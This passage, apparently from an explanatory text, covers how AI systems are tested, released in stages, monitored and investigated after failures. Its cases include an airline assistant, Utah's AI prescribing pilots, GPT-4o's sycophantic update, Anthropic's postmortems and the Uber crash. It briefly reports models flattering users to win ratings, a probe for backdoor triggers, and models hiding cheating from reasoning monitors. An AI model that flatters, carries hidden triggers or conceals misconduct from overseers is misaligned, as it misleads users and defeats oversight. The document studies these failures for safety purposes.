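These continuations have to run on a copy of the system. To make a copy possible, the airline can save the relevant booking records before each irreversible action, along with the model version, the complete input to every model call, the tools' replies and the state of any random number generator. The copy also needs simulated tools for payments and email, so its results apply to the live system only as far as the simulation is realistic. Without the saved inputs, even a careful reading of the run is much less reliable, as the results on TraceElephant show.

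When no copy is possible, the engineer's explanation of a single failure remains a hypothesis. The airline can still test the proposed repair on new runs, but it needs far more of them. If the failure occurs in 2% of requests and the repair halves that rate, the airline needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At $1.84 a run, both sets together cost about $8,500, compared with about $74 for the 40 continuations from a restored state.

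A model can also supervise the run live and stop a mistake before it becomes irreversible. In Canale and Soulis's tests, the supervisor saw each refund, email or other irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. On the 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 30.6 points as a supervisor, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. It tended to use its one replacement early to make the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, raised the success rate by 43.5 points.

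Each of the five supervisors also interrupted between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. This did almost no harm in the simulation because the agent usually completed the task anyway. But an airline would have to pay for the checks, which averaged about 9 to 11 per run across the supervisors, and the passenger might have to wait longer.

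## Deciding on release when the tests are incomplete

Suppose the airline repairs its assistant, and the new version pays no wrong refunds in 500 runs on cases drawn from real requests. By the zero-failure bound, it could still pay a wrong refund in up to 0.6% of uses. More testing would lower that figure, but at some point the airline has to decide whether to release the assistant, and to how many passengers.

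| What the decision depends on | The airline's answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant pays a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 100 uses |
| Tested scope | Individual bookings, including on days with heavy delays |
| Remaining uncertainty | A failure rate of up to 0.6% within that scope, and an unknown rate outside it |
| Harm if the claim is wrong | About $200 for each wrong refund |
| Reversibility | Staff can switch the assistant off in minutes and correct most refunds later |

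If 1,000 passengers use the assistant, the airline should expect at most about 6 wrong refunds, costing $1,200. If a million use it, that maximum rises to about 6,000 wrong refunds, costing $1.2 million. The 500 test runs may therefore justify a small release but not a large one.

The answer changes if the failure is showing one passenger another's passport details, because the airline can switch the assistant off but cannot undo the leak. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't reverse the release either, since other people keep their copies.

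When the harm is small and correctable, the airline can use the results of each stage to decide how large the next can be. Suppose it accepts at most five expected wrong refunds per stage. After n cases in total without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the next stage can include 5/(3/n) ≈ 1.67n passengers. Starting from 500 runs without a failure, the stages could have about 830, 2,200 and 5,900 passengers, as long as staff check every case and find no wrong refund.

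### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient consents, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The system then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages.

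| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least 4 weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least 8 weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | No limit given | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

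Accounts of the later stages differ. ABC News reports that the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases it is about 0.6%. At that rate, a third stage with 10,000 patients could include 60 wrong prescriptions. That may be tolerable for creams and gels, but it would not be for drugs that can cause serious harm.

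To move past the pilot's first stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It could therefore pass with five disagreements in 100 cases. If all five were its own mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The condition on adverse events adds little assurance, since even a true rate of 3% could produce none in 100 patients, and some side effects may take longer than four weeks to appear.

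Both bounds assume that the reviewers miss nothing. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides about an earlier pilot, reports that clinicians agreed with that pilot's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the AI, but because clinicians sometimes disagree, a physician's verdict is an imperfect standard. If reviewers overlook 30% of errors, 500 cases in which they find none give a bound of about 0.85%. A second physician helps only if the two make different mistakes, and both may miss something that the scan and questionnaire do not show.

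The bounds also assume that later patients resemble the early ones. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Results from adults would be weaker evidence for these younger patients.

Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If both figures describe the same cases, clinicians disagreed with up to about 400 recommendations, and the seriousness of those disagreements matters most. The first 100 patients add only 1% to the number of cases, so they are more useful for exposing problems that appear only in live use, such as poor photographs or patients who misunderstand the instructions.

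### How long a weekly sample takes to find an error

If a physician in the third stage checks 50 randomly chosen cases a week, an error that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases will take an average of 20 weeks (1,000/50) to appear in the sample.

| True error rate | Average time to find one | Time for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 weeks | 60 weeks |
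| 1 in 10,000 | 200 weeks | 599 weeks |

The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most 40 weeks of the pilot for the third. At 50 cases a week, the physician would check 2,000 cases and still have a 14% chance of never seeing a 1-in-1,000 error.

The number of patients affected before a reviewer sees an error depends on the share of cases checked. With a 10% sample, the first error a reviewer sees is, on average, the tenth the system has made, however rare the errors are. The system has to make 29 errors before there is a 95% chance that a reviewer has seen at least one. Doubling the sample to 20% halves the average from ten errors to five.

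Nolla's physicians also review every reported side effect, so they should find an error much sooner if it gives a patient a bad rash. The sample is mainly needed for errors that nobody reports, such as a cream that does nothing. Reviewers could find some of these faster by checking more of the doubtful cases, such as those with blurred photographs, and weighting the results to account for the extra checks.

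### What other evidence can add

Limits on permitted use can rule out some harms without any testing. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. If the software enforces the list, the system cannot prescribe a dangerous dose of an oral drug. But it still has to recognise severe cases, and a treatment on the list may be wrong for a particular patient.

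Doctronic, the company in the earlier Utah pilot, uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are the firmer protection because they don't depend on how a user behaves.

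A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The airline's safety case might rest on five claims: the test cases resemble real requests, the grader catches wrong refunds, the live version is the one tested, the refund function blocks overpayments, and staff can switch the assistant off in time. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. By listing the claims, the airline can see which one to strengthen, but it can still overlook another claim that the case depends on.

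Waymo uses such a case to decide on releases, but its public statements do not include the argument for returning to freeways in June 2026. So when its cars entered closed lanes again, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was wrong or a condition was missing.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Engineers can do this for small components around a large language model, though nobody can do it for the model's general behaviour. Amazon's developers built a mathematical model of Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and used the proof checker Lean to prove, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through automated testing, some of which compared the working code with the mathematical model. In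 December 2025 Amazon announced that its customers could use Cedar rules to control which tools an AI agent may call.

The airline could write such a rule to enforce its cap on refunds, which is the ticket price. The proof would show that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule is adequate, so the assistant could still refund the full price to a passenger who is owed nothing.

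Inspecting a model's internals could help when its outputs in tests look safe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals, for instance to detect the hidden trigger in Srivastava's proof. If γ is the share of triggered cases that the probe recognises, plus the share of other cases that it correctly clears, minus 1, then

m = (18 / (γ²ε²)) × ln(12/η)

samples are enough to estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε, with a probability of at most η of a larger error. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, γ is 0.8. Estimating the loss to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples. With a probe that is right 70% of the time, it takes four times as many.

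These numbers are discouraging, though they are sufficient rather than necessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator who has cases from real use and can judge their outcomes needs only about 740 for the same precision. The probe is more useful for flagging individual suspicious cases, and someone has to know what it should look for. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on small models' internal signals, and it missed about half of the labelled mistakes in short runs. It could help an engineer choose which runs to read, but it is far too unreliable to be the basis for approving a release.

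### The dispute over learning from deployment

Utah's officials see monitored release as a way to get evidence they could not get otherwise. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told KSL that the state lets a company depart from the normal rules "for a little while" to assess whether its service could be beneficial. He also pointed to the long waits, high prices and shortage of workers in the present system. Kalra and Paddock had made a stronger version of the argument about evidence in the case of driverless cars: some failure rates are so low that only large-scale use can measure them.

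In April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after it launched. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical judgment about side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgment patients could stay on poor treatment for months or years.

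Boyd and the head of the state's licensing division refused. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noted that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the company had to report monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the objection is mainly to what comes later, when the system renews prescriptions by itself and physicians check a random sample.

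After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal, so the record describes the AI and the physician together. The cases where they disagreed are better evidence about the AI alone, and Doctronic rated the risk in these as none, minor, or minor to moderate. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

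Some of these objections are weaker for the acne pilot. According to Boyd, members of the licensing board helped develop it. Patients consent, the treatments are mild, and anyone who reacts badly can stop using them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) restricts Nolla to the services in its proposal and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

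Monitoring is a poor safeguard when even the first failure is unacceptable. Finding one error in every ten is tolerable if the errors are useless creams, but not if each can kill someone. It is even less acceptable if the victims never agreed to take part. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Monitoring for misuse might let a company block the next attempt, but it cannot reverse a successful one. Those releases depended on the safeguards working from the first day, which a company has to test before release.

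Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Staged release eases the dilemma only where regulators can stop a release in time.

### Testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

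The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The developer must test the system before it goes on sale, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. After the sale, the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, they could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

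The Act leaves the thresholds to the developer, so it does not settle whether 500 clean cases are enough. It allows a developer to test a system such as hiring software on real people before it goes on sale, normally for up to six months and with their informed consent. Someone must be able to effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial of the rail operator's hiring tool could meet that condition if recruiters kept every application and could reconsider anyone the tool had ranked too low.

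## Investigating failures after release

Once a system is in use, its developer often learns of a failure from complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The developer then has to find the cause from a few complaints, usually while the system keeps running and changing.

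Suppose twelve passengers complain that the airline's assistant refunded the wrong half of a return ticket. The airline's investigation has five steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. The airline stops deleting old logs and saves the model version, instructions, tool replies and booking records for the past month.
2. Establish what happened. Staff check all 20,000 refunds from that month, not just the twelve complaints. They find 6 wrong refunds among the 10,000 paid before 9 March and 54 among the 10,000 paid afterwards.
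3. Reproduce the failure. In a copy of the system, the assistant repeats the mistake in 70% of runs on the 54 later cases.
4. Test rival causes. On 9 March the provider updated the model, and the airline added an instruction to settle refunds in a single message. With the old model and the new instruction, 68% of runs still fail. With the new model and without the instruction, 4% do.
5. Ask why earlier checks missed it. Only two of the airline's 500 test cases involved a half-used return ticket, and the airline had not rerun them after adding the instruction.

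Only one in five affected passengers complained, so the airline would have missed most of them if it had relied on complaints. The 19,940 correct refunds show that the failure rate rose ninefold, so the extra failures were not just the result of more refunds. The new instruction cannot explain the six earlier failures, so the airline still has at least one other cause to find.

### What investigators usually lack

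*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors include the training data, the developer's instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors include an unclear request or a tool that is out of service. Cognitive errors include misreading a request or choosing the wrong action. Because cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, an investigation that finds an agent misread a fare, for example, still has to find which of those factors led to the misreading.

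To trace the chain further back, an investigator needs evidence that is often missing.

| Missing evidence | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the system has changed since the failure |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the developer's own wording caused the behaviour |
| State of the tools | Whether the agent made a mistake or received bad data |
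| The user's circumstances | What the user meant, and what harm followed |
| Number of uses without a failure | How common the failure is, and whether it has become more common |

In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in Grok's hidden instructions. Someone who saw only the replies might reasonably have suspected the training data. Ezell and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a request limit keeps it from looking up the customer's orders. Its answers look like poor reasoning to an investigator who doesn't have the lookup tool's logs.

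One recommendation is that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and records of tools, and give them to investigators on request. An agent's chain of thought can be especially useful, but investigators cannot rely on it to reveal misconduct. In some research, penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about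 24 hours.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the release checks. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

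The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same ratings that the update had introduced as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore tend to do well in the test too, and a larger sample would not have fixed this.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Then only 31% of the updates that worry them are faulty. That is too few to justify cancelling every such release, but enough to justify spending a few days finding out what bothers the testers. OpenAI now says it will block launches based on such qualitative signals,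 even when A/B results look good.

The cause is less certain than the missed warnings. OpenAI believes that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

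### Three faults that looked like a worse model

Outages are easier to investigate than drops in answer quality because requests fail outright, while a system that still answers, but less well, produces no error message. OpenAI (2026) traced two interruptions on 25 July 2026, lasting about 85 minutes in total, to one incompatible configuration update.

In August 2025, users began complaining about Claude's answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its models.

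| Fault | Start | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix on 4 September, with the rollout still unfinished on one outside platform |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
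| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed from 4 September |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong type of server. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

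Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem would also have been hard to detect in an average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of tasks on the right server and 50% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 1.3 million runs before the change and another 1.3 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% of tasks went to the wrong server, about 3,300 runs before and 3,300 after would be enough. An evaluator who knew which server handled each task could compare the servers directly and would need only about 90 runs on each.

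The token fault had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token when temperature was zero, because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Whether that bug appeared depended on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. This was a sensible precaution, but it is unclear whether Sonnet 4 ever had the fault.

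Privacy rules slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The list of affected models also kept growing. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes.

### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

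- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

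Anthropic changed the reasoning effort deliberately, and its tests had already shown slightly worse results at the medium setting. The company misjudged how much users would mind, a mistake that more testing of the same kind would not have corrected.

The bug that cleared old reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside Anthropic, made it hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were not using the same builds as the public. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public build.

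Engineers examined the instruction about length by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. But the 2026 faults did not affect the API, which developers use to access the model directly, so even continuous testing there would have missed them.

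### The crash in Tempe

Both companies investigated themselves and decided what to publish. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated a crash involving an Uber test car. The car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

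| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
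| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The one-second delay was meant to prevent hard braking after false alarms. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely.

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no interaction at that time, and video showed her placing a phone in the centre console. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

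Investigators also looked at what else could have prevented the death. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation was based on perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, the standard car either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In Uber's simulation, its later software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

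How Uber ran the programme also contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division. Its fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, which was far too little to show much about the risk of deaths.

The NTSB could reach these conclusions because Uber supplied its sensor data, which investigators compared with data from Volvo's separate recorders, and because police obtained the streaming records. No outside body checked the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts in this way.

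### Cause and blame

The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. An investigator looking for causes asks which changes would have prevented the harm, while a court deciding on blame also asks what each party had a duty to do and could have foreseen.

In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. That ranking does not follow from the experiments alone, since either an attentive operator or working emergency braking would probably have prevented the death.

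Uber could have planned for both the pedestrian's mistake and the operator's without excusing either. The pedestrian broke Arizona law, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgment. But Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and they routinely met pedestrians who did. The software still did not treat such a crossing as a pedestrian's likely goal. The operator's inattention was also foreseeable, because research had long shown that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails.

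The airline should treat passengers' mistakes the same way. Suppose 1 in 200 passengers mistypes a booking number, and 1 in 50 of those wrong numbers belongs to someone else. In a million uses, 100 passengers would reach a stranger's booking. Their typing errors are one cause, but the airline can prevent most of the harm by asking for a surname as well. An investigator who records only "user error" would leave the missing surname check unfixed.

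### What incident databases can show

The public AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm involving AI. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects incidents from news reports and counts only harm that has occurred. Legal definitions also differ. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody has been harmed.

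These databases are useful for finding failures that a test plan has left out. One credible report of a chatbot inventing a refund policy is enough reason for the airline to test for it. They are much less useful for measuring how often such failures occur, because

expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance that someone reports a failure.

A system with more reported failures doesn't necessarily fail more often, because the share of failures that people report varies. Suppose two assistants are each used a million times. One fails 10,000 times, and people report 1% of the failures, which makes 100 reports. The other fails 2,000 times, and people report 10%, which makes 200. The second assistant looks twice as bad although it fails a fifth as often. The chance of a report depends on press interest, whether the victim knows that AI was involved, and the company's own records. Lin and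 colleagues note that companies reporting crashes to US regulators differ in their access to crash information, so better monitoring can make a company look less safe.

Incidents are difficult even to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether harm from one model across many people or deployments should count as one incident or many. OpenAI's flattering update could be one incident or thousands, depending on the rule. They also report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries study routinely. Incident databases are also less useful for finding causes because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they depend largely on public information, which usually excludes hidden instructions, chains of thought and private logs.

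### Auditing systems in use

An auditor can look for failures without waiting for someone to report them. Vadlamani and colleagues propose a statistical approach in which the auditor writes each requirement as a measurable limit, uses live data to estimate how likely the system is to be breaking that limit, and calls for action when that likelihood passes a threshold. The developer then uses the result to correct the system.

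Whether a system is judged to have failed can depend on which limit is chosen. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software used in US courts to predict which defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, while its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. Both kinds of claim can be true of the same software.

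| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk labels that prove correct | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one if they are in group A. More data would not settle which measure the auditor should use. Vadlamani and colleagues write that agreed specifications are even rarer for the safety of AI systems.

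Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a sound system every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Some of the sequential methods that Vadlamani and colleagues cite limit this risk no matter how often the auditor tests. To use these methods, the auditor still needs to know which outcomes were failures, and in live use that information can arrive late or never. Their paper is a proposal, and its worked example is the COMPAS dispute, so it provides no evidence yet that such audits would catch an agent's failures in time.

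Limited access also makes failures harder to investigate. A company's own staff can examine the model, its training and its logs. Regulators and trusted auditors may see some of this, but independent researchers and users usually see only inputs and outputs. That can be enough to detect a change. In an independent audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. InfoQ considers the symptoms she reported a close match to Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm all her claims. Nobody could tell from the session files which of Anthropic's changes was responsible. Even with the source code and records of its own experiments, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug that cleared old reasoning.
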